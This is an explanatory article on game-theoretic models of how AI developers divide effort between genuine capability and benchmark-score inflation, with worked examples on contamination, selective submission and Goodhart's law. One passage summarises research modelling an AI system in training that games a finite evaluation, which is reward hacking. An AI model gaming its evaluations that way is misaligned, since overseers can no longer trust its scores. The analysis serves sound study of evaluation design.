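# Game-theoretic models of how AI developers divide effort between real capability and benchmark scores

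## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the game-theory terms needed

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI models as a set of tasks and a metric, which people together take to represent some ability. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. MMLU, for example, consists of college-level multiple-choice questions, and its score is the share a model answers correctly. Users of a benchmark want to know a model's ability, which they cannot observe directly. A developer can raise the score by making the model more able, or by doing work that helps on that benchmark and little else. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In 2026, several groups of researchers used it to analyse how developers respond to benchmarks when their rivals are responding too.

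A leaderboard lists models in order of score. Some leaderboards combine fixed tests. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that evaluates models, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, and when version 5 came out in October 2026, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. Arena, which began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena, uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer, and the site converts the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. The top ratings are close. For the week of 16–22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report in the Chinese technology press, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, seven ahead of the runner-up, with two points separating seventh place from tenth.

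A high leaderboard rank brings rewards. Branford and Kraft count praise, downloads, citations and the trust of institutions among them. Chief executives recite their company's MMLU number to shareholders, as Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Willison (2025) remarked that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores, and The Next Web (2026) reported that labs refer to the Arena rankings before releases and product decisions. It is harder to say how much of this the rank itself causes. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, cite evidence that rank correlates with commercial adoption, but a better model would presumably rank higher and would also win more customers without a leaderboard. A modeller can avoid the question by taking the reward for each rank as given and asking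 how developers respond. The ranking that matters also need not be the overall one, since a small model can win among small models.

The model in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* lets each developer assign its own value to first place in many separate rankings, such as those for models under a certain size or for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### From shared training data to shared tests

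For most of the history of machine learning, a benchmark consisted of a training set and a test set. Everyone trained on the same examples, so a difference in score pointed to a difference in method. The arrangement had weaknesses, since the test sets were on the internet and researchers competed over them for years, but the rankings held up. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, as on the much bigger ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other datasets.

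Language models changed this. They are trained on enormous crawls of the web and whatever else the developer adds. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that most influential benchmarks for these models supply only the test. Competitors once used the same training data, but now the choice of data is one of the main things they compete on, and the evaluator usually does not know what the data contains.

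### Three ways to gain score without ability

The most direct way to inflate a benchmark score is to train on the test questions. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data contamination, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. It can easily happen by accident when a crawl covers much of the web. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that every major language model tested contained detailed information about standard test datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Researchers agree that test data should stay out of training, but outsiders can rarely prove that it was used because the developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their training data.

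*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for practices that use knowledge about the evaluation tasks at training time. These practices don't require any test questions. A developer that expects four-option multiple-choice questions can mix thousands of other multiple-choice questions into the training data. It can also try several data mixtures and keep the one that does best on the benchmarks, which tailors the model to the test without training it on any test items.

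Selective submission raises the published score without changing the model. A developer tests several variants privately and publishes only the best result, or reports only the benchmarks that came out well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If the variants are equally able, the gain comes from luck. With ten such variants, and independent, normally distributed measurement errors with a standard deviation of five points, the best score will on average be almost eight points above the true score. That is more than the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. If the variants differ in ability, picking the best is partly good engineering. Some overstatement appears even without gaming, because the top scorer in a noisy ranking has probably been lucky, an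 effect that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse.

Of these practices, training on the test task is the hardest to call cheating, because benchmark rules often do not exclude it and much of it is work that customers want. A raw language model predicts the next piece of text, but its users want questions answered, and closing that gap is a normal aim of research. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organisers let everyone do rather than ban.

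In practice, too, this is hard to distinguish from genuine improvement. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a computer's command line, and compares all of them with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to look for overlap. Such a check can catch copied questions, but it cannot show whether the training made a model better at command-line work in general or at the particular kind in the benchmarks. It probably did some of each. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) also distinguishes task-level relatedness from leakage of individual test items.

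A formal model can separate the two kinds of effort by definition. Genuine effort, written *a*, raises an AI model's underlying ability and through it the score. Benchmark-targeted effort, written *b*, raises the score on a given benchmark without raising ability. A real project like the command-line training set combines *a* and *b* in proportions that somebody would have to measure.

### What Goodhart's law leaves open

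Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, written about British monetary policy in 1975, was narrower. He said that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, two of which fit benchmarks closely. In the regressional kind, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, which is another case of the winner's curse. In the adversarial kind, people with their own goals respond to the measure by finding ways to raise it without advancing the goal it was meant to track.

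The law predicts the direction of the distortion, but not whether strong or weak developers distort their scores more, how much effort they spend on it, or which rules would make them stop. We can answer all three questions with a formal model, but only by making assumptions about costs and rewards that may be wrong.

### A game with two developers

Suppose the players are two invented developers, Ash and Birch. Ash's model has an ability of 70 and Birch's has an ability of 68. This starting ability, fixed before the game begins, is the developer's type, written θ. Each developer can hold back, so that its score equals its ability, or make a benchmark-targeted push, which costs 4 and adds three points to its score. First place brings a reward of 10 and second place brings nothing, so the prize gap, the difference in reward between neighbouring ranks, is 10. A player's payoff is its reward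 minus its cost.

| | Birch holds back | Birch pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | Ash 10, Birch 0 | Ash 0, Birch 6 |
| **Ash pushes** | Ash 6, Birch 0 | Ash 6, Birch −4 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If Ash holds back, Birch's best response is to push, since its score of 71 beats Ash's 70 and the prize covers the cost. Ash's best response is then to push as well and retake the lead at 73. Birch is now paying 4 for second place, so it does better to hold back. Ash can then hold back too and save its money, and the cycle starts over.

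A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. It is pure if no one randomises. The table has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one developer would gain by switching. It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer pushes with a fixed probability that leaves the other indifferent between pushing and holding back. If Ash pushes with probability *p*, a push earns Birch 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* on average, which equals the zero from holding back when *p* is 0.6. A push always earns Ash 6, and holding back earns it 10 times the chance that Birch holds back, so Birch must push with probability 0.4. These probabilities can also be read as each developer's beliefs about a rival whose plans it cannot see, so neither has to randomise.

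This small game gives quantitative results that Goodhart's law does not. Ash, the stronger developer, pushes more often than Birch, to defend its lead. Together they spend an average of 4 competing for a prize of 10. Birch's weaker model comes first 16% of the time, whenever Birch pushes and Ash does not.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the others see it and respond. Chen and colleagues model benchmarking as a game in which the designer leads by committing to an evaluation protocol without knowing the developers' abilities, and the developers then choose their efforts simultaneously. Suppose that Ash and Birch's designer can adopt a stricter protocol under which a push adds only one point. The designer might keep the questions secret or use tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. A push now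 takes Birch to 69, still short of 70. In the resulting pure equilibrium, both developers hold back and the leaderboard ranks them correctly.

The designer works backwards from these responses. If a correct order is worth 20 to the designer and a wrong one is worth nothing, the old protocol is worth 16.8 on average and the strict one is worth 20 minus its running cost. The designer should pay for the strict protocol as long as it costs less than 3.2 to run.

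### Marginal returns and curvature

Ash and Birch could only push or hold back. Real developers choose how much effort to put in, so their choice depends on how returns and costs change with each unit. The marginal return is the extra score or ability from one more small unit of effort. Suppose successive units add 8, 5, 3 and 2 points to a score. The total rises to 18, but by less each time, so the returns are concave. Costs are usually convex, which means each unit costs more than the last, as when the same four units cost 1, 2, 4 and 8. If each point is worth 0.5 to the developer, the units bring in 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The developer should do only the first two, because the third costs 4 and returns 1.5.

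Chen and colleagues assume both shapes for benchmark-specific training. The first batch of suitable data may be easy to assemble while further batches get harder, and a score levels off as it nears the model's ceiling on that test. Concave returns alone do not guarantee a pure equilibrium, because in a race for rank the payoff jumps when one developer overtakes another, and that jump is enough to cause the kind of cycle that Ash and Birch were in.

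The jump disappears if developers care about how often they win head-to-head comparisons. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) define a developer's payoff as its expected win rate minus its cost. Its chance of winning rises smoothly as its capability pulls ahead. They look for pure equilibria, which describe stable investment plans, and prove that one exists if costs are convex and returns diminish fast enough relative to the curvature of the win-probability curve. If that curve is logistic (the S-shaped curve common in rating systems) and an investment of *x* produces a capability of *k* log(1 + *x*), their condition reduces to *k* ≤ 1.

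One of their examples has two developers and two equally weighted categories, such as maths and coding. A developer that invests *x* in a category gets log(1 + *x*) if it is the developer's strong category and a quarter of that if it is the weak one. Every unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong category and nothing in the other. At that point it wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its strong category, and a little more investment there would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, exactly the cost. Investment in the weak category would raise it by only 1/36 per unit, which is less than the cost.

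Each developer wins half of all comparisons, as it would if neither had invested, but its payoff is 1/18 lower. Users are still better off, because all investment in this game increases real capability. The game includes genuine effort *a* but not benchmark-targeted effort *b*, so we can't use it to predict how a developer would divide its money between them.

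## How a developer divides effort between real ability and score

The simplest way to introduce benchmark-targeted effort is to start with a single developer that has no rivals.

Let *g*(*a*) be the ability a developer gains from genuine effort *a*, and let *h*(*b*) be the extra score it gains from benchmark-targeted effort *b*. Its score is *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), because a more able model also answers more of the benchmark's questions. Each point of score earns the developer *p* through attention and sales. Each unit of ability earns a further *m* through rewards that don't depend on the score, such as revenue from customers who stay because the model does their work well. Effort costs *C*(*a* + *b*). This depends only on the total, so an hour of a researcher's time or a day on a cluster costs the same for either use.

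Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, similarly model a score as latent quality plus a systematic bias plus noise, and they count strategic optimisation among the sources of the bias. They take the bias as given, but we want to know how much of it a developer will spend effort to create.

One more small unit of genuine effort adds *g*′(*a*) to ability and the same amount to the score, so it earns (*p* + *m*)*g*′(*a*). One more unit of benchmark-targeted effort adds *h*′(*b*) to the score alone and earns *p* · *h*′(*b*). Both cost the same. If one of them earned more, the developer could gain by moving a little effort across, so when it does some of each, its best split satisfies

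(*p* + *m*)*g*′(*a*) = *p* · *h*′(*b*).

Under this rule, the developer earns the same money from its last unit of genuine work as from its last unit of benchmark-targeted work. A point that comes from ability earns an extra *m*, so the last unit of genuine work adds fewer points than the last unit of benchmark-targeted work (half as many if *m* equals *p*). A developer can therefore care a good deal about ability and still do some benchmark-targeted work, as long as the first unit of that work is productive enough.

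### A worked example

For illustration, suppose that *g* = √*a*, *h* = √*b*, *m* = 1 and effort costs 0.5 per unit. The derivative of √*a* is 1/(2√*a*), so the developer raises *a* until its marginal return, (*p* + 1)/(2√*a*), falls to 0.5. This gives √*a* = *p* + 1, and the same step for *b* gives √*b* = *p*.

With *p* = 1, the developer chooses *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, so its ability is 2 and its score is 3. If the stakes rise to *p* = 4, perhaps because investors have started to read the leaderboard, the developer chooses *a* = 25 and *b* = 16, so its ability is 5 and its score is 9.

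The higher reward leads the developer to put in more effort of both kinds, which raises the model's ability from 2 to 5. Users therefore have a better model, even though the genuine share of effort has dropped from 80% to 61% and the score now overstates ability by four points instead of one.

### When total effort cannot grow

That result assumed the developer could go from 5 units of effort to 41 at the same price, but a lab a month before a release can't add many staff or chips. If total effort stays at 5 units and *p* rises again, the rule for the split still applies, and in this example it makes the ratio of *a* to *b* equal to ((*p* + 1)/*p*)².

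| | *a* | *b* | Score | Ability | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 per unit, *p* = 1** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| **0.5 per unit, *p* = 4** | 25 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 61% |
| **Total fixed at 5, *p* = 1** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| **Total fixed at 5, *p* = 4** | 3.05 | 1.95 | 3.14 | 1.75 | 61% |

If total effort is fixed, the higher reward raises the score from 3 to about 3.14 and lowers ability from 2 to about 1.75, because the developer can only increase benchmark-targeted effort by reducing genuine effort. So whether higher stakes reduce ability depends on whether total effort can expand.

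Genuine effort satisfies (*p* + *m*)*g*′(*a*) = *C*′(*a* + *b*), so ability rises only if *p* + *m* grows by a larger factor than the marginal cost of effort. In the example, *p* + *m* goes from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5. If the marginal cost stays constant at 0.5, ability rises. If total effort is fixed, the relevant marginal cost is the return a unit of effort would have brought in its other use. That return goes from 0.5 to about 1.43, a factor of almost 2.9, so ability falls.

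Most real cases presumably lie in between. If the marginal cost is a tenth of total effort, the developer again starts at *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. Raising *p* to 4 then roughly doubles its total effort and brings its ability to about 2.5, a much smaller gain than with a constant marginal cost.

The table also contains a warning for anyone who wants to judge these effects from outside. The genuine share falls to 61% whether ability rises or falls. The gap between score and ability is even worse as a guide, because it widens by three points in the case where users gain and by only 0.4 in the case where they lose. (The exact match in shares comes from using square roots for both kinds of return, and other curves would move the shares differently.)

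A single AI developer can probably expand its effort over a year or two. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which funders decide how much to add to each developer's budget based partly on benchmark scores. The funders draw on fixed pools of capital, so money that goes to one developer is unavailable to the others. This is an assumption of the simulation, not evidence about real investors, but it illustrates how the industry as a whole might be much less able to expand its effort than a single developer, if they are all bidding for the same money, chips and researchers. Effort also has a ceiling in the game that Raman and colleagues model, because a win rate can't exceed 1 and so no developer spends more than the equivalent of 1 on investment.

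### When the developer cares only about the score

When *m* is zero, the reward *p* appears on both sides of the rule and cancels, which leaves *g*′(*a*) = *h*′(*b*). If total effort is fixed, the size of the reward then has no effect on the split, so making the benchmark less important would not shift effort toward real ability. In the example, the developer puts 2.5 units into each activity and ends up with an ability of 1.58, whether a point is worth a dollar or a million dollars. If total effort can expand, the reward still affects how much the developer does, so a higher *p* would increase both ability and inflation.

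When *m* is positive and the total is fixed, the developer's division of effort depends only on the ratio of *m* to *p*. Raising *m* or lowering *p* can therefore undo the damage from higher stakes. In the example, the developer's ability fell to 1.75 at *p* = 4. Raising *m* from 1 to 4 would return it to 2, as would cutting *p* to 1. Customers who try out models on their own work before paying would tend to raise *m*.

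Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) start with the case without *m* in *Performance Manipulation*, a study of contestants in machine-learning competitions. Before they add prizes, a contestant's payoff is the expected score minus the cost of total effort. They call *a* creative effort and *b* mechanistic effort, and they assume that skill, the contestant's type θ, raises the return on creative effort but doesn't affect the return on mechanistic effort. They prove that there are two skill thresholds. Contestants below the lower one do only mechanistic work, those above the upper one do only creative work, and those in between do both.

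The two extremes are corner solutions. They cannot occur in the square-root example, where the marginal return to each activity is unlimited at zero effort. They can occur if a contestant divides one unit of effort between creative work *a* and mechanistic work *b*, with returns θ log(1 + *a*) and log(1 + *b*). When all the effort goes to *b*, the marginal return to *b* is ½ and the marginal return to *a* is θ. A contestant with a θ below ½ therefore does only mechanistic work. By the same reasoning, one with a θ above 2 does only creative work, and one with a θ of exactly 1 divides the effort evenly. If ability is also rewarded directly, at the same rate as the score (*m* = *p*), both thresholds halve, and the contestant who split evenly now does only creative work.

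In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI system in training that divides a fixed budget of effort over several dimensions of quality, while the evaluation covers only some of them. The system weights each dimension by a mixture of the evaluation's reward and the dimension's true value, so a dimension outside the evaluation gets only the true-value part. Wang and Huang prove that these uncovered dimensions never get more effort than they should, and in general get less.

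Suppose a system divides 5 units of effort between two equally valuable dimensions with square-root returns, and the evaluation covers one of them and makes up half of the mixture. The system then spends 4 units on the covered dimension and 1 on the other, although 2.5 on each would be best. Total value is 3 instead of about 3.16, a small loss of about 5%. Wang and Huang describe such distortion as a structural equilibrium that no fix will remove. Under their assumptions this is correct, but they compare the outcome with the best use of the same budget. Their theorem doesn't imply that stronger evaluation makes the uncovered dimensions worse than before, because a system or developer with a growing budget can give a dimension too small a share of effort and still improve it.

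### The multitask model

All of these models descend from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why so many people work for a fixed wage. Standard theory implied that an employer with a decent measure of performance should tie pay to it, limited only by the employee's dislike of risk. Yet even home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and homeowners hate them.

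Their explanation starts from the observation that most jobs involve several tasks. An agent (the employee or contractor) divides effort among the tasks at a private cost. A principal (the employer or customer) benefits from all of them but sees only noisy measures, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to those measures. The tasks interact through the agent's cost. If spending more time on one task makes time on another more costly, a bonus for the first also discourages work on the second.

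Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss things like curiosity and clear writing. They derive the best bonus for a teacher who teaches some of both. Leaving risk aside, it equals the value of a little more work on basic skills minus the value of the other teaching this work displaces. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 12 an hour. The bonus should then be 10 − 6 = 4. If the other teaching is worth 24 an hour, the bonus should be −2, which means the school would do best to penalise high scores. If scores are noisy and the teacher is risk-averse, the best bonus is closer to zero.

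Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a building contractor gives the clearest argument for a fixed wage. They assume that the cost of effort depends only on total effort, as in the one-developer model, and that people will do some work without a bonus because they don't mind working up to a point. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not care, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner. On a fixed wage, the contractor works up to that point and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner prefers. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all the hours on punctuality and the job becomes worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

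Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to questions from the statewide tests, a close analogue of training a model on the test set. *Teacher Incentives*, by Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias, analyses a randomised trial in Kenya, which gives better evidence of how teachers in general respond. The programme rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' test scores. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the reward but not on unrelated ones. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, while their attendance and the homework they set stayed the same, so the extra preparation seems to have come on top of their usual work. This result is milder than critics of test-based pay feared, but the programme produced very little general learning.

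### How far the analogy goes

The central mechanism applies fairly easily to AI developers. Staff and computing power used for one kind of training are not available for another, so when developers are rewarded for what a benchmark measures, they give up more by working on anything it doesn't measure.

The argument for very weak incentives applies less well to developers. A developer's genuine effort raises the benchmark score, while a contractor's care does nothing for punctuality, so a small reward for score can't eliminate genuine work the way a small reward for punctuality eliminates care. With 5 units of effort and *p* = 0.1, the example developer still puts 4.96 units into ability. The contractor's problem does return in full for qualities that a benchmark doesn't measure. If a test consists of short questions, work on a model's reliability over a week-long task may add nothing to the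 score, and *m* is then the only incentive to do it.

Another difference is that a homeowner wants both punctuality and care, while nobody wants benchmark-targeted effort for its own sake. Qiu and colleagues use this to distinguish their model from the multitask literature. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for agents who manipulate the measure, for example by making the accounts look better than they are. They note in a footnote that the best bonus then balances the genuine effort it encourages against the effort wasted on manipulation.

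The one-developer example shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose someone could set the reward *p*, valued ability at 5 per unit and counted the cost of all effort, at the constant price of 0.5. With *p* = 0, the developer reaches an ability of 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 4.5. With *p* = 4, the developer receives the full value of each unit of ability, which would be ideal if benchmark-targeted work didn't exist. Ability is then worth 25 and effort costs 20.5, so the surplus is 4.5, the same as with no reward. The best reward is *p* = 2, with a surplus of 8.5.

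A benchmark designer doesn't pay developers, so it can't put them on a fixed wage as an employer could. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multitask model to benchmarks by assuming that the lab values the score itself, minus its costs and a charge for risk, while the designer chooses how much each test item counts. In this model, halving the weight of every item halves the lab's effort. On a real leaderboard, halving every score would only change the units, and customers and investors would go on rewarding the same models. Item weights can steer effort from one item to another, but it is hard to see how a designer could use them to weaken the overall incentive.

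The rewards come from many people who don't coordinate. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, published scores influence which model customers adopt, and the model's true capabilities determine how satisfied they are afterwards. The same customers supply something like *p* when they choose a model and something like *m* when they decide whether to stay. The simulated customer types also differ in how far they trust a leaderboard over their own experience. A company that relies more on its own trials shifts the balance a little towards *m*, but it bears the whole cost of those trials while other customers get most of the benefit, so we should expect companies to run too few.

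Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also covers tools other than pay. An employer who can't reward a task directly can make it more attractive by ruling out activities that compete with it, as when an office bans personal phone calls. They conclude that such restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure, and they see much of what people dislike about bureaucracy as a sensible response to that difficulty. A benchmark designer would also like to rule out benchmark-targeted effort, but the ban would be hard to enforce because the designer usually can't see the training data, and because work like the command-line training set mixes benchmark-targeted effort with effort on real ability.

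The benefit of a successful ban again depends on whether total effort can expand. At *p* = 4 and a constant price of 0.5 per unit, the example developer would drop its 16 units of benchmark-targeted effort and save 8 in costs. Its ability would stay at 5, so users would get the same model with a score that better reflects its ability. With total effort fixed at 5, the developer would move the freed effort into genuine work, and its ability would rise from 1.75 to 2.24.

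## How diminishing returns decide which effort grows

A developer facing competition often has to reach a higher score than it would otherwise choose. It can raise its score through more genuine effort, more benchmark-targeted effort, or both. To see which, suppose the developer earns money only from its score (*m* = 0) and wants to reach a target score with as little effort as possible.

When *m* is zero, higher stakes alone no longer change how developers divide effort between real capability and benchmark scores, so any change in the division comes from how quickly the returns to each kind of effort diminish.

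### The curvature rule

The cheapest way to reach the target satisfies the rule from the last section, *g*′(*a*) = *h*′(*b*). Now raise the target slightly, so that the developer adds *da* units of genuine effort and *db* units of benchmark-targeted effort. The two marginal returns must still be equal afterwards. The first changes by *g*″(*a*)*da* and the second by *h*″(*b*)*db*, where the double prime marks the rate at which a marginal return changes as effort grows. Setting these changes equal gives

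*da*/*db* = *h*″(*b*)/*g*″(*a*).

If both returns diminish, both second derivatives are negative, so their ratio is positive and both efforts grow. Most of the extra effort goes to the activity whose marginal return falls more slowly. Suppose one more unit of genuine work lowers its marginal return by 0.02 points, while one more unit of benchmark-targeted work lowers its own by 0.06. The ratio is then 3, so three of every four extra units go to genuine work.

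A developer can divide extra effort very differently from its existing effort. It might spend 90% of its effort on benchmark-targeted work and still respond to tougher competition mainly by doing more genuine work, if more benchmark-targeted work would add little.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a contest makes contestants do more of both kinds of work if they would do some of each without it and both returns are strictly concave, meaning that marginal returns always fall as effort rises. The theorem does not determine the proportions, which can be very unequal. If *g* is *a* to the power 0.9 and *h* is *b* to the power 0.5, genuine effort grows by 5% for every 1% of growth in benchmark-targeted effort, so a developer that doubles *b* multiplies *a* by 32.

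### What convex costs change

The cost function *C* does not appear in the curvature rule. Since *C* depends only on total effort, a developer always minimizes cost by reaching a given score with the least effort. A convex *C* limits how high a score is worth reaching. Two developers with the same returns but very different cost functions would choose different totals of effort, but they would divide any given total identically.

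This result depends on both activities drawing on one pool of resources. If genuine work needs scarce senior researchers, while a developer can buy benchmark-like training data from contractors at a steady price, the two activities have different cost curves. Suppose both returns are square roots, genuine effort costs *a*²/2 and benchmark-targeted effort costs *b*. The developer then equates marginal return per unit of cost across the two activities, which gives *b* = *a*³. A developer that doubles its genuine effort from 1 to 2 also raises its benchmark-targeted effort from 1 to 8, although the returns to both have the same shape. The scarcity of senior researchers shifts growth toward benchmark-targeted effort, just as more steeply diminishing returns to genuine effort would.

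### Four shapes of return

Qiu and colleagues work out four examples in an appendix. In each, θ is again the contestant's skill and γ is the productivity of benchmark-targeted work. They interpret γ as the capability of the AI tools contestants can use for routine tasks. The numbers below illustrate what happens when the target rises.

| Score | θ and γ | Target score | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
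| θ*a* + γ*b* | 2 and 1 | 4 → 6 | 2 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| θ√*a* + γ√*b* | 2 and 1 | 5 → 10 | 4 → 16 | 1 → 4 |
| θ*a* + γ√*b* | 2 and 2 | 4.5 → 6 | 1.75 → 2.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| θ(1 − e^(−*a*)) + γ*b* | e and 1 | 2.72 → 4.72 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

With θ*a* + γ*b*, neither kind of work has diminishing returns. Each unit of genuine work adds θ and each unit of benchmark-targeted work adds γ, so a developer puts all its effort into the more productive one, whatever the target. If γ is 1, a developer with a skill of 1.01 does only genuine work, while an almost equally skilled developer at 0.99 does only benchmark-targeted work.

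When the score is θ√*a* + γ√*b*, the rule *g*′(*a*) = *h*′(*b*) gives *a*/*b* = θ²/γ² at every target. Doubling the score takes four times as much of both efforts, and the genuine share stays at 80%. Qiu and colleagues call this form Cobb-Douglas, but it is a sum of square roots. A Cobb-Douglas function multiplies powers of its inputs, so a developer with no benchmark-targeted effort would score zero. In both forms, the mix that requires the least total effort stays the same as output grows.

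When the score is θ*a* + γ√*b*, only the return to benchmark-targeted work diminishes. The developer does this work until its marginal return, γ/(2√*b*), falls to θ, which happens at *b* = γ²/(4θ²). If θ and γ are both 2, that is 0.25 units, worth one point. The developer therefore reaches any target up to 1 through benchmark-targeted work alone, and earns every point above 1 through genuine work. The 4.5 in the table is the score this developer would choose without a contest if each point were worth 1 and a total effort of *e* cost *e*²/2. A contest that raises the score to 6 therefore adds only genuine effort. A less skilled developer, with θ = 1, would do one unit of benchmark-targeted work before turning to genuine work, and its score would overstate its ability by two points instead of one.

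The form θ(1 − e^(−*a*)) + γ*b* reverses this. Genuine work adds at most θ points, and its marginal return, θe^(−*a*), falls to γ when *a* = ln(θ/γ). With θ = e and γ = 1, this happens after one unit of genuine work. A developer aiming for a score below 1.72 does only genuine work, and any points above that come from benchmark-targeted work. In the table, the score rises by two points while ability stays at 1.72, so users gain nothing from the tougher competition.

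Only the sum of square roots is strictly concave in both efforts. The other three forms each have a constant marginal return to at least one activity, so the theorem that both efforts rise does not apply to them. They are its limiting cases. As the curvature of *g* shrinks towards zero, *da*/*db* grows without bound and nearly all the growth is in genuine effort, while as the curvature of *h* shrinks, nearly all of it is in benchmark-targeted effort. Tougher competition can therefore be almost entirely good or almost entirely wasteful within the theorem's assumptions, so a policy argument that relies on competition has to address curvature.

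### Increasing returns and sudden switches

Returns can also increase, at least at first. A half-developed training method may not improve a model at all, in which case the whole gain comes from finishing it.

Equal marginal returns no longer guarantee a good split in that case. If a developer at such a split moves a small amount *x* of effort from one activity to the other, the score changes by about ½(*g*″ + *h*″)*x*². When *g*″ + *h*″ is positive, a move in either direction raises the score, so the split is worse than those nearby and the developer will leave it, often to put all its effort into one activity. The second-order condition for a stable mix is therefore *g*″(*a*) + *h*″(*b*) < 0.

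One activity can have increasing returns and still satisfy this condition, provided the other's returns diminish faster. If *g*″ is +0.02 and *h*″ is −0.06, the curvature rule gives *da*/*db* = −3, so a developer facing a higher target adds three units of genuine work for each unit of benchmark-targeted work it drops. The developer shifts because genuine work has become productive enough to replace some of the benchmark-targeted work.

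A minimum scale for research produces larger jumps. Suppose research adds nothing until the developer has put in 4 units, then adds two points per unit, while *b* units of benchmark-targeted work add 2√*b* points. The developer can score 5 with 6.25 units of benchmark-targeted work alone, or with the same total effort split into 6 units of research, for four points, and 0.25 units of benchmark-targeted work, for one. As the target rises past 5, research goes from none of the developer's effort to 96% of it. The developer's gain in ability jumps from 0 to 4, while its score and total effort barely change.

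If the two activities swap roles, genuine work adds 2√*a* and benchmark-targeted work takes 4 units of effort to set up, perhaps because the developer must first build a copy of the test environment and a generator of similar tasks. With a target just below 5, the developer does 6.25 units of genuine work and ability rises by 5. With a target just above 5, it builds the environment and cuts genuine work to 0.25 units, and the ability gain falls to 1. The damage may also outlast the competition, because a developer that already has the environment doesn't need to repeat the set-up. Even if the target later fell to 4, it would still do only 0.25 units of genuine work.

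*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English-French language models, contains a small game with an entry cost. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to mix into its training data, and gains in proportion to how far it exceeds the others' average. Any contamination brings a fixed cost, plus a further cost and a chance of detection that both grow with the amount. If the gain is 3 per unit, the growing cost is 1 per unit and the fixed cost is 0.5, then, leaving detection aside, contaminating benefits a developer only above a level of 0.25. In equilibrium, either no developer contaminates or all do so at the same positive level, bearing the costs without gaining an advantage.

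S-shaped returns, which first increase and then diminish, also affect how many benchmarks a developer targets. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) analyses how someone should divide practice time among equally valuable skills when the return per hour peaks at some intermediate amount of practice. The best plan is to give that amount to as many skills as possible and nothing to the rest, provided the amount divides the total time evenly and there are enough skills to use all the time. By the same logic, if a developer has 12 units of effort for benchmark-targeted work and ten similar benchmarks, and the return per unit peaks at 3 units, it would target four benchmarks and ignore the other six.

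### Which shapes fit language models

Much of the recent evidence on returns comes from reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to answers that pass an automatic check. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that test loss, a measure of error, falls as a power law in resources, so each further reduction of the same size takes more resources than the last. It also finds that moderate reuse of the same problems works well, because the total volume of training data matters more than the number of distinct problems. That would slow the decline in returns to benchmark-targeted work, since a developer with only a few thousand benchmark-like problems can reuse them several times.

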